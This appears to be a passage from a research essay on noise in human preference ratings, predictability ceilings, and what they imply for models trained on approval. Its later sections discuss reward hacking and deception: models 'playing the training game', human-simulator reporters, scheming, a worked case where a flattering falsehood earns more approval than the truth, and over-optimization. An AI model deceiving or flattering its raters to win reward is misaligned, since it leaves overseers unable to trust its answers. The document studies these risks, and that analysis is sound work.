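AI judges also give different verdicts when they judge the same answers again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on pairs of chatbot conversations, with the same prompt and settings. The most consistent, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3 per cent of the pairs. Krippendorff's alpha between runs ranged from 0.265 to 0.563.

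How much a judge's answers vary between runs depends on a sampling setting that the developer controls, so a judge that picks A in seven runs out of ten does not reliably predict a 70:30 split among people. With sampling turned off, the judge picks the same answer every time, even when people disagree. More runs give a better estimate of the judge's own tendencies, which may differ from people's. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, increasing the number of runs from 10 to 30 reduced Gemma's squared error only from 0.125 to 0.122, while asking it once to reason and then state a probability gave an error of 0.107.

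Repeated runs are more useful for finding the favourite. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had Qwen3-32B check summaries for factual errors, its accuracy against human labels rose from 79.4 per cent for a single run to 80.6 per cent for the majority verdict of three. They also conclude that turning sampling off harms performance, but for this model the drop was only 0.2 points, less than the usual difference between runs.

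A judge's confidence in its verdict is not a forecast of how much annotators will disagree either. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item on which 60 per cent of annotators choose one label. A judge that is certain of the majority label is right, but a developer who takes that certainty to mean that annotators agree will overlook the other 40 per cent.

Even a judge's stated confidence in its forecast of the split can be misleading. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Two random halves of the 100 annotators differed on average by 8 percentage points, meaning that 8 per cent of one half's votes would have to change to match the other half's. The model's forecasts were off by about three times as much,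 although its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

Lail's method tries to separate the judge's uncertainty about the split from the raters' disagreement. It combines the judge's forecast with the available human verdicts and learns how many verdicts the forecast should count as. In a test with dice of known bias, the estimated uncertainty about the odds fell from 0.19 to 0.05 as the number of observed rolls grew, while the estimated randomness of the dice stayed almost constant and close to its true value.

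On ChaosNLI, the judge's forecast was worth about five human verdicts. Lail chose a tenth of the items to receive another human verdict. Choosing items where the judge lacked knowledge removed 83 per cent more error than choosing those with the greatest total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing verdicts worked about as well, because the method gave the judge's forecasts almost the same weight on every item and did not identify which were likely to be wrong.

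## Is the noise that remains unpredictable in principle?

Whether the remaining noise is unpredictable depends on what information the predictor has. Even the best predictor will always get some verdicts wrong if it has only the two answers and the rater's past verdicts. A predictor with full information about the rater's brain might get fewer wrong, and no experiment so far rules that out.

### Ceilings and information

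For a predictor with information I, the predictability ceiling is

C(I) = the average, over all cases, of the probability of the likeliest verdict given I.

More information never lowers this ceiling, because the predictor can ignore it. Suppose a rater chooses answer A 80 per cent of the time when it appears on the left of the screen and 40 per cent of the time when it appears on the right, and the interface picks the side at random. A predictor that doesn't know the side does best by always naming A, and is right 60 per cent of the time. A predictor that knows the side does best by naming A when A is on the left and B when A is on the right, and is right 70 per cent of the time, even though the rater behaves the same way in both cases.

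Engineers who estimate the risk of structural failure have long faced this question. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a better model could reduce it, and aleatory otherwise. Chabridon (2020), in lecture slides, describes the distinction as more a modelling choice than a matter of nature.

Recent machine learning papers make much the same point. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as random. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the same uncertainty would count as a lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* adds that what a simple model treats as noise can become structured variation in a richer one.

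More data of the wrong kind does not reduce uncertainty, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves with a small example. A hidden coin toss determines the label the predictor has to guess, but all the training labels come from cases the coin doesn't affect. Adding more of these labels never reduces the uncertainty, but one label from a case the coin does affect removes it. In preference data, the hidden fact could be whether a rater likes short answers. If both answers in every pair the rater had judged were equally long, we couldn't learn this from thousands more such pairs.

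Developers can't directly tell from a model which kind of uncertainty remains. Kirchhof and colleagues describe results in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty predicted human annotators' noise as well as estimates of aleatoric uncertainty did. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for too many concepts to fit into two categories. For ratings, it is clearer to list the information the predictor is given than to use these terms.

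| Information | What it could explain | Can a developer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and both answers | Views of quality and biases that raters share | Yes |
| The rater's identity | Little by itself, but it connects one person's verdicts | Usually |
| The rater's past ratings | Lasting tastes, habits and misunderstandings | Yes, if the dataset keeps them |
| Screen layout, earlier items and time worked | Effects of order, drifting standards, some effects of fatigue | Only if the rating platform logs them |
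| The state of the rater's brain | Possibly everything else | No |

Past ratings can noticeably improve predictions, but they leave out whatever is specific to the occasion. Some of that is easy to record, such as what the rater judged just before. Rahnev and Denison (2018) report in their review of perception research, *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, that people's responses often depend on the previous trial. People usually tend to repeat their last response, though some studies found the opposite.

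Rahnev and Denison also reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged which way a pattern was tilted, in four sessions each. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person significantly favoured one of the two responses, and these preferences were fairly stable from session to session. This may be because people default to the same response when they are unsure. A rater who always clicks on the left-hand answer when undecided would be predictable on the pairs where their verdicts look most random, if the predictor knows which answer is on the left.

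Fatigue may be less useful to a predictor. If tired raters favour shorter answers, a record of how long they have worked would help to predict their verdicts. But if fatigue only makes them more erratic, a predictor could use the same record to estimate the probability of each verdict more accurately, but not to tell which answer they will choose.

A platform could also record how raters read. In the experiment by de Langis and colleagues, people mostly reread the answer they went on to choose, so a program given a record of their reading could probably have predicted some verdicts better than one given only the texts. But that information exists only once the rater has started reading.

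### The double-pass method

Vision researchers use the double-pass method to measure how much of the variation in a person's answers comes from inside the person. In a typical experiment, the participant sees two noisy images and says which one contains a faint signal. The noise differs from trial to trial. Later, the researchers show exactly the same images again, with the same noise. Because the images are identical, any change in the answer must come from something in the participant.

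Suppose a participant is right on 75 per cent of trials. If the visual noise caused all the errors, the participant would make the same errors when the trials were repeated, and the two sets of answers would match completely. If internal noise caused all the errors, the answers would match only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore estimate the internal noise from the share of answers that are correct and the share that match.

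People are much closer to the lower figure. According to *Intrinsic noise*, vision scientist Peter Neri's summary of his own work, people change their answer about one time in four when an identical trial is repeated and the signal is hard to detect. In 2010, Neri pooled more than 400 estimates from 40 participants, for both sounds and images. On average, internal noise was about 1.3 times as large as external noise, which is the effect of random variation in the stimuli.

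Both noises are measured as standard deviations, so internal noise accounts for 1.3² / (1 + 1.3²), or about 63 per cent, of the combined variance. If both follow a bell curve, a participant with this much internal noise who is right on 75 per cent of trials would give the same answer to a repeated trial about 71 per cent of the time, which is close to what researchers observe.

Neri concluded that the best possible model of a participant would predict between 70 and 84 per cent of individual answers. The lower figure is the rate at which participants repeated their own answers, and the upper one comes from the bound derived earlier for raters. With two options, a repeat rate of 70 per cent would give an upper limit of 82 per cent. The published limit is higher, probably because some tasks had four or eight options.

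In these experiments, the second half of each block of 100 trials repeated the first half in a different order, and participants did not notice. The repeats were close together, so a mood that lasted all afternoon would have affected both answers alike. The method measures only the variation that arises between a trial and its repeat, so a longer gap could reveal more variation.

### Predictable biases and unpredictable noise

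In *Leveraging decision consistency to decompose suboptimality in terms of its ultimate predictability*, a commentary on Rahnev and Denison's review, Wyart (2019) argues that researchers should use repeated trials to separate two causes of imperfect decisions, biases and noise. Biases are ultimately predictable because they push a person towards the same answer each time, whereas Wyart considers noise inherently unpredictable.

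Researchers can use this approach without knowing what the biases are. They fit a model to people's choices, simulate the same trials twice and count how often the simulated choices match. If people's own choices on repeated trials match more often than the simulated ones, some of what the model treats as noise must be a bias that the model leaves out.

The same test would work for a reward model. Suppose the model gives every preference pair odds of 70:30, and these odds are correct on average. Simulated raters choosing at random with those odds would repeat 58 per cent of their verdicts. Suppose real raters repeat 68 per cent. The calculation used for the lasting share then gives (68 − 58) / (100 − 58), so about 24 per cent of the variance that the model treats as chance would come from something stable, such as the raters' tastes.

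Wyart's evidence comes from an experiment in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016). Participants saw a sequence of 2 to 16 tilted patterns, about three per second, and judged which of two or three "decks" the patterns came from. Each deck favoured a particular tilt, but a single pattern could come from any of them. An ideal observer would add up the evidence from all the patterns and choose the most likely deck.

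In one version of the experiment, every sequence appeared twice at different times, without the participants' knowledge. Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed 33 per cent of the deviation from ideal choices to stable biases with two decks and 37 per cent with three. Wyart gives 32 per cent for two decks. The remaining deviation, roughly two-thirds, did not repeat when the same sequence appeared again.

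These are shares of the deviation from ideal choices, not of all choices. In the first version of the experiment, a simulation that included only the participants' errors in weighing and combining evidence departed from the ideal choice on about 13 per cent of trials. Most choices were therefore predictable from the patterns alone.

Drugowitsch and colleagues found that participants gave too much weight to the most recent patterns and to those that were nearly vertical or horizontal. These two biases explained 72 per cent of the stable part with two decks and 46 per cent with three. A model that included them could have predicted choices that an ideal observer would not make.

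Wyart mentions two limitations. Effects that carry over from one trial to the next count as noise unless the researchers include them in the model, because the trial before the repeat differs from the trial before the original. Biases that change during the experiment also count as noise. Both problems make people look less predictable than they are.

Neither seems to have mattered much in this experiment. Drugowitsch and colleagues accounted for participants' slight lean towards the deck that had been correct on the previous trial, which made up only 7 per cent of the stable part with two decks and 1 per cent with three. To look for drift, they compared repeats close together with repeats far apart, and found no significant difference. The first and second halves of the experiment also gave similar results.

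Both limitations could matter much more for raters, who may work on a project for weeks and become stricter as they see more answers. In a retest a month later, that change would look like inconsistency, even though a predictor given the dates of the ratings could learn it.

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) propose in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that much of the variability in behaviour comes from imperfect reasoning about the evidence rather than from noise in the brain, which is the usual explanation. For example, a rater might judge answers by a crude rule that depends on some small detail, and the verdicts would look random to anyone who hadn't recorded that detail. But if imperfect reasoning were the only cause, people would repeat their answers when every detail was the same. Drugowitsch's participants often didn't, so crude rules can explain only part of the variation in that task.

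The repeated trials show that neither the stimulus nor the person's stable habits explain the other part of the variation. They don't show that this part is "inherently unpredictable", because they hold the stimulus fixed but not the participant's brain, which is never in exactly the same state twice.

### From perception to preference ratings

The figures from perception experiments don't carry over directly to ratings of AI answers. Researchers make perception tasks hard on purpose, usually by adjusting the signal until people answer correctly about three times in four. Preference datasets mix close pairs with easy ones, such as a sensible summary paired with a garbled one.

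People repeat their answers much more often when the stimuli are easy to tell apart, even if their internal noise stays the same, because a clear difference usually outweighs the noise. If the signal were strong enough for the participant whose internal noise is 1.3 times the external noise to get 95 per cent of answers correct, that participant would repeat about 92 per cent of answers instead of 71, by the same calculation as before.

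The 68 per cent self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is close to the 70 to 75 per cent in perception experiments, but this may well be a coincidence, because both figures depend heavily on how many items were close calls.

Reading two answers also differs from doing a perception task. A rater can reread a sentence, check a fact or think for another minute, all of which might reduce noise. But the rater also has to decide what matters, which researchers specify in advance in a perception task. The rater might decide that a friendly tone makes up for a missing detail, for example, and may decide differently next time.

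A result from Drugowitsch and colleagues suggests that noise could matter for ratings as well. In the first version of their experiment, which used two decks, 89 per cent of the variability came from how people weighed and combined the evidence. Seeing the patterns and selecting a response each contributed only about 6 per cent. *Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, calls variation in how people weigh and combine evidence computational noise, to distinguish it from noise in the senses or in the response. Raters also have to weigh and combine many pieces of evidence, so plenty of time to read wouldn't necessarily make them consistent.

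Longer answers don't necessarily make verdicts noisier overall. In the deck task, variability grew with the number of patterns, but accuracy grew too, because the evidence added up faster than the noise. The same could happen with two long answers if one is better throughout. But if one is more accurate and the other is clearer, more text may not help the rater decide.

Neri's summary also mentions a 2012 study that applied the double-pass method to lexical decision, in which people judge whether a string of letters is a word. That task is closer to reading, but far from comparing two essays. To get a comparable estimate for preference ratings, researchers would have to show raters the same pairs again in the same layout, vary the time between repeats, and report results separately for close and easy pairs.

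### Determinism and missing facts

Some people would say that no verdict is unpredictable in principle, because the rater's brain is a physical system. Its state at the start of the task, together with the words on the screen and everything else that reaches the rater, determines which button the rater presses. If the same rater gives a different verdict the second time, something in those conditions must have been different. On this view, "noise" is a name for what we don't know, as with the coin toss, and a predictor who knew enough could give the exact verdict.

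This argument is consistent with all the experimental results. A participant who changes one answer in four could be completely deterministic, as long as the relevant brain state differed on those trials. The double-pass method can't distinguish this from real randomness.

The premise is open to doubt, however. On common interpretations of quantum mechanics, some physical events are not determined by anything earlier, and it is unclear whether such events ever change a close decision. Even if they don't, determinism doesn't make a verdict predictable in practice. The predictor would have to measure a huge number of details precisely, finish before the rater decides, and avoid disturbing the rater.

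The opposing position is that a predictor lacks some of the information that affects a verdict. A reward model gets two texts and, at best, a history of the rater's verdicts. These don't show that the rater slept badly or will lose concentration halfway through the second answer. If two occasions look identical to the predictor but lead to different verdicts, it must give the same prediction for both and will be wrong about one of them. More training data and a larger model can improve its estimate of the odds, but they can't supply the missing information.

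People who take this position must concede that the limit comes from the information the predictor has, not from the rater. A platform that logged layout, timing and reading behaviour would make more accurate predictions possible. Even for a predictor with only texts and ratings, "never" is slightly too strong, because verdicts from a few minutes ago may reflect the rater's current state. For example, ten quick choices of the left-hand answer in a row suggest that the rater has stopped reading.

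The determinist's argument shows at most that the missing facts exist, which doesn't help any existing predictor. The second position is the relevant one for a model that predicts verdicts from text and past ratings, because its input lacks those facts whether or not the universe is deterministic. Such a model can give only the odds of each verdict.

In many cases, though, knowing the odds is almost as useful as knowing the verdict. If a rater would choose the better of two summaries 99 times in 100, a predictor that always names that summary will be wrong one time in 100, and the rater would give the same verdict twice about 98 per cent of the time. But when the odds are 55:45, even a perfect estimate of them leaves the predictor wrong 45 per cent of the time.

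An average rate of self-agreement doesn't show how consistent raters are on individual pairs. They could be moderately consistent on every pair, or they could always repeat their verdict on some pairs and choose at random on others. The average rate of agreement between people has the same limitation.

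## What does the ceiling change for a model trained on human approval?

The predictability ceiling changes little for a model trained to win approval. Such a model needs only the odds of each verdict to find answers that raters are likely to approve. Any gain from predicting raters comes mainly from errors they share and repeat. Occasion noise makes those errors harder to learn but doesn't remove the gain.

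### Odds are enough to win approval

Suppose a model can give either of two answers to a question, and raters approve the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. The model gets the most approval by always giving the first, and it can do this without predicting which one rater in ten will reject that answer. Its estimates of the approval rates can also be rough, since a model that estimated 70 and 65 per cent would make the same choice.

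A model that knew the verdict in advance would gain a little approval, because it could switch to the second answer whenever the rater was about to reject the first. If the verdicts on the two answers are independent, it would fail only when the rater disliked both, which happens 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 per cent of the time, so approval would rise from 90 to 96 per cent. With two answers that raters each approve half the time, it would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. Noise therefore lowers the approval that an approval-seeking model can get, but an honest model can't foresee the verdicts either.

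A model can also account for the risk of getting caught by learning how often raters check answers, even if it can't predict which raters will check a particular one. Suppose that raters approve a flattering falsehood 85 per cent of the time if they don't check it and 5 per cent if they do, while they approve the plain truth 70 per cent of the time. The falsehood then wins more approval as long as raters check fewer than about 19 answers in 100.

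In RLHF, the language model's reward comes from the reward model, not from individual verdicts, and the reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. Noise in the raters' verdicts can make those scores less accurate, but it doesn't make them unpredictable.

### A model chooses what its raters see

Researchers measure a ceiling on a fixed set of pairs, but a model in training writes its own answers. If more than half of raters approve an answer, the ceiling for predicting a verdict on it equals its approval rate. A model that switches from answers with 60 per cent approval to ones with 95 per cent therefore makes verdicts easier to predict, although the raters haven't changed. Training on approval also favours uncontroversial answers. On a political question, a firm opinion might please 55 per cent of raters and a cautious summary of both sides 80 per cent. The model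 can give the summary without learning which raters would have liked the opinion.

One simple way to select answers is best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws several answers from a language model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tried this with LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model that they had first trained to follow instructions. Crowdworkers preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 44 per cent of the time without selection and 51 per cent with it, though the program never had to predict a particular crowdworker's verdict.

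The ceiling can also be lower for a model's own answers than for a fixed dataset. Two answers from the same model tend to be similar in quality, and researchers in the 2020 summarization project agreed on such pairs only about 65 per cent of the time. But when raters split almost evenly, a model loses little approval by giving the less popular answer.

### Why rating errors favour a model of the evaluators

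Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would make the video look good by tampering with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using people's answers about cases simple enough for them to judge.

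Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" turns the system's own information about the vault into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. Where a person makes a mistake, only the human simulator reproduces it, so training favours that reporter. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two score equally, and the result depends on which one the learning process tends to find. Christiano and colleagues devote most of their report to this error-free case.

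Ajeya Cotra extended the argument to a whole AI system in a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagines a company that trains a very capable model on human feedback across many tasks. When evaluators believe something false and the model has better information, an honest answer earns less reward than the one they expect. For example, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have earned more reward by concealing that the Earth orbits the Sun.

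Cotra says a model is "playing the training game" when it makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible and knowingly disregards the developers' intentions whenever that earns more reward. She argues that more thoughtful evaluators, or tests designed to catch lies, would change how the model plays the game but not its incentive to play. Honesty can at best earn as much reward as playing the game, and only if the training data contain no case in which the model could tell that dishonesty would earn more. The essay assumes that the company takes only basic precautions, an assumption she doesn't claim is realistic.

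Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes "training gamers", which aim at the reward process, from "training saints", which aim at the thing it rewards. He compares the first to an engineer who works for a good performance review and the second to one who just tries to make good widgets. Both engineers do well if the reviews are accurate, but if reviewers always overrate shiny widgets, the second gets worse reviews than the first.

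Ratings can also penalize honesty in a model that isn't pursuing reward. Carlsmith borrows the example of asking an AI whether it wants to help humans. A rater would probably prefer a cheerful yes to a long, uncertain answer, even if the uncertain answer is truer, and training then makes the cheerful answer more likely whatever the model's goals. A model could also get higher ratings from raters who prefer long answers by learning to treat length as part of quality, without representing the raters. Ratings alone can't distinguish this model from one that estimates quality accurately but overrides that estimate to please people.

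### How noise changes the advantage

In the following example, one answer in each preference pair is truly better. On 80 per cent of the pairs, raters lean 75:25 towards the better answer. On the other 20 per cent, a shared bias makes them lean 75:25 towards the worse one. A model that always names the better answer matches a rater's verdict

0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65 per cent of the time.

A model that always predicts the raters' favourite is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the other model. Without noise, every rater would choose the favourite every time, and the two models would score 100 and 80 per cent. Noise therefore halves the advantage of predicting raters, from 20 points to 10.

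The general formula is

advantage = w(2c − 1),

where w is the share of pairs on which raters favour the worse answer, and c is the share of verdicts that go to the favourite, assumed equal for all pairs. If w is zero, predicting raters has no advantage over predicting quality, however noisy the verdicts are. The advantage also disappears if c is 0.5, because raters are then tossing coins and have no error to exploit. Anywhere in between, noise shrinks the advantage but leaves it positive.

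A smaller advantage takes more labels to detect. The difference between the two models reaches twice its sampling error after roughly 16 verdicts without noise and 76 with it. Halving the difference alone quadruples the number of labels needed, and the greater variance of noisy verdicts accounts for the rest of the increase. Even 76 is very few compared with the roughly 42,000 verdicts in MultiPref. With that many independent verdicts, the same test could detect raters favouring the worse answer by only 51 to 49 on a fifth of the pairs.

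These numbers apply when somebody compares two finished models. A model in training also has to learn which pairs raters misjudge. Learning this may be easy if raters just overrate long answers, but it could take far more data if their errors follow no obvious rule.

The advantage can be larger if the model has information about the rater. Suppose the 75:25 splits come entirely from lasting differences between raters, each of whom would always repeat a verdict. A model that had learned every rater's tendencies could then predict all the verdicts, while the model of true quality would match only 65 per cent of them, so the advantage would rise from 10 points to 35. An assistant that learns from one user's approval over many conversations could therefore exploit that user's personal errors as well as errors most people share.

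### Would training find the higher-scoring strategy?

The example shows which model scores higher, but training might not produce that model. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye et al)* argues that flaws in the reward don't automatically select a model that exploits them. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded output, and showing that the resulting model will exploit every flaw would take a further argument. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the model tries, so a model that never gives the false answer raters would have preferred never receives the extra reward for it.

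That objection is strongest for language models that learn from their own attempts. It applies less to a reward model or a reporter, which learns directly from people's labels. Every mislabelled pair pushes such a model towards the mistaken label, whether or not it would have given that answer itself.

Carlsmith agrees that a model trained by reinforcement learning need not have reward as its goal. He still finds it natural to expect goals close to reward, because they lead to highly rewarded behaviour. Goals that are easy to separate from reward, such as curiosity, would sometimes lead to behaviour that scores badly, which developers could detect and penalize.

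Another objection is that honesty may be simpler or more natural to learn, so a model would learn it even if it earned somewhat less reward. Noise makes this more plausible. In the example, a model that knows which answer is better, but not which pairs raters misjudge, minimises its log loss by giving the better answer a probability of 65 per cent. Its average loss is then 0.647. A model that also knows which pairs raters misjudge can reduce this to 0.562. That knowledge therefore lowers the loss by 0.085 per verdict, compared with 0.50 without noise.

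Over 10,000 verdicts, those differences add up to about 850 with noise and 5,000 without. A built-in tendency towards honesty acts roughly like a fixed handicap on the rival strategy. If that handicap were 2,000 on this scale, honesty would lose with 10,000 clean verdicts. It would win with 10,000 noisy ones, but lose once there were more than about 24,000. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but noise might similarly delay the problem without preventing it.

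Christiano and colleagues describe a similar margin of error. A method that learns the honest reporter from perfect data will also learn it from data with a small enough amount of error. Cotra is less optimistic, and considers it risky to bet that deep learning will be powerful enough to produce a transformative model but will still favour honesty when another strategy consistently earns more reward.

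### Reducing the errors

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to keep errors within the margin. One is to have people compare a reporter's answer with an alternative and penalize it only if it is unambiguously worse, rather than whenever it fails to match an arbitrary human choice. In the example with 75:25 splits, if raters declined to judge three-quarters of the pairs on which they favour the worse answer but judged all the others, the advantage of predicting raters would fall from 10 points to about 3.

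They would also train an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken. For the errors that remain, they suggest finding the few labels that most affect the reporter's behaviour and rechecking or discarding them. They discuss error rates as low as one in a billion and think these may be achievable if people judge only when they are confident. Ordinary preference data are far less reliable, since raters often disagree about which answer is better.

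Rewarding a reporter for giving variable answers wouldn't solve the problem. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter calculates how likely a person would think each possibility is, then picks one at random with those probabilities. Its answers would vary, but they would still come from a simulation of the human.

### When noise is not neutral

Random noise that affects all answers equally doesn't change which one gets more approval. If a quarter of verdicts flip at random, an approval rate of p becomes 0.25 + 0.5p. Approval rates of 90 and 60 per cent for two answers would then fall to 70 and 55 per cent. The difference is half as large, but a model trained to maximise approval should still choose the first answer.

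Noise that leans one way can change which answer raters prefer overall. Suppose that raters always choose the better answer when they are attentive, but are too tired to judge 60 per cent of the time. If tired raters toss a coin, the better answer still wins 70:30. If they choose the longer answer instead, a worse answer wins 60:40 whenever it is longer. Each rater's verdict still varies between occasions, but together the raters reward length over quality. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency in their data was systematic and leaned in one direction, so real ratings may contain noise of this kind.

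Noise also matters if a model memorizes individual labels. In the example with 75:25 splits, a model that memorized one verdict per pair would fit its training data perfectly, but a fresh verdict on the same pair would match the memorized one only 62.5 per cent of the time. A model that knew only which answer was truly better would predict raters slightly more accurately, at 65 per cent.

Any false patterns that a reward model learns from random verdicts cause errors in its scores on new pairs. Some of these errors will be large, especially since reward models tend to be overconfident on pairs that people disagree on. A language model trained on the scores can then learn to give answers that the reward model overrates, even if few raters would like them.

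### Over-optimization in AlpacaFarm

As a model is trained to get higher scores from a reward model, people's approval of its answers often rises and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. Dubois and colleagues found evidence that variability in the ratings contributes to it.

Researchers built AlpacaFarm to simulate human raters with language models. Their simplest simulated rater, OpenAI's GPT-4 with a single prompt, agreed with the majority verdict of three crowdworkers 65 per cent of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66 per cent). But when they used this rater both to train models and to judge the results, over-optimization didn't appear. The simulation would have led researchers to train their models for much longer than human ratings justified.

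They then created a pool of 13 simulated raters that used different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random during training. With these raters, approval rose and then fell, as it did with human ratings. The effect was strongest when the varied pool and random reversals were combined, but it also seemed to occur with reversals alone.

Dubois and colleagues measured each rater's variability by comparing single verdicts with the majority of three others. The single verdict differed 10 per cent of the time for the GPT-4 rater, 35 per cent for the crowdworkers and 43 per cent for the pool with reversals. The researchers suggest that variable ratings make the reward model less accurate, which would leave more errors for training to exploit. This hypothesis fits the arithmetic, because if a quarter of the verdicts are reversed, 10,000 comparisons contain at most about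 as much information as 2,500 without reversals.

The experiment can't show whether shared errors cause over-optimization, because the same kind of rater both trained and judged the models. If GPT-4 consistently overrates some kind of answer, a model that learns to produce it will keep improving by GPT-4's standards. The steady improvement therefore doesn't show that the answers were getting better by anyone else's standards.

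Dubois and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare answers from models trained with each kind of rating against answers from the same older OpenAI model as before.

| Ratings used for further training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Varied simulated raters with random reversals | 43% |
| A single GPT-4 rater | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

Consistent simulated ratings worked better than noisy ones, but the crowdworkers' ratings worked best, even though they were much noisier than GPT-4's. This is probably because the crowdworkers' own preferences recurred often enough for the model to learn them despite the noise.

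Some of those preferences may have been errors. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated raters tended to prefer longer answers, and training on either kind of rating made the models' answers longer. Best-of-n sampling with 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. The crowdworkers gave the small model trained on their ratings a win rate of 55 per cent, slightly higher than ChatGPT's 53. Dubois and colleagues think this is because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short.

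Longer answers can also be more useful, so the change in length doesn't prove that the models copied a mistake. A clearer test would use questions that have known answers but that raters reliably get wrong. Researchers could train a model on the raters' verdicts and see whether it gives the correct answer or the one raters prefer. They could then repeat the training with some verdicts reversed at random to measure how much noise stops the model from learning the raters' errors.
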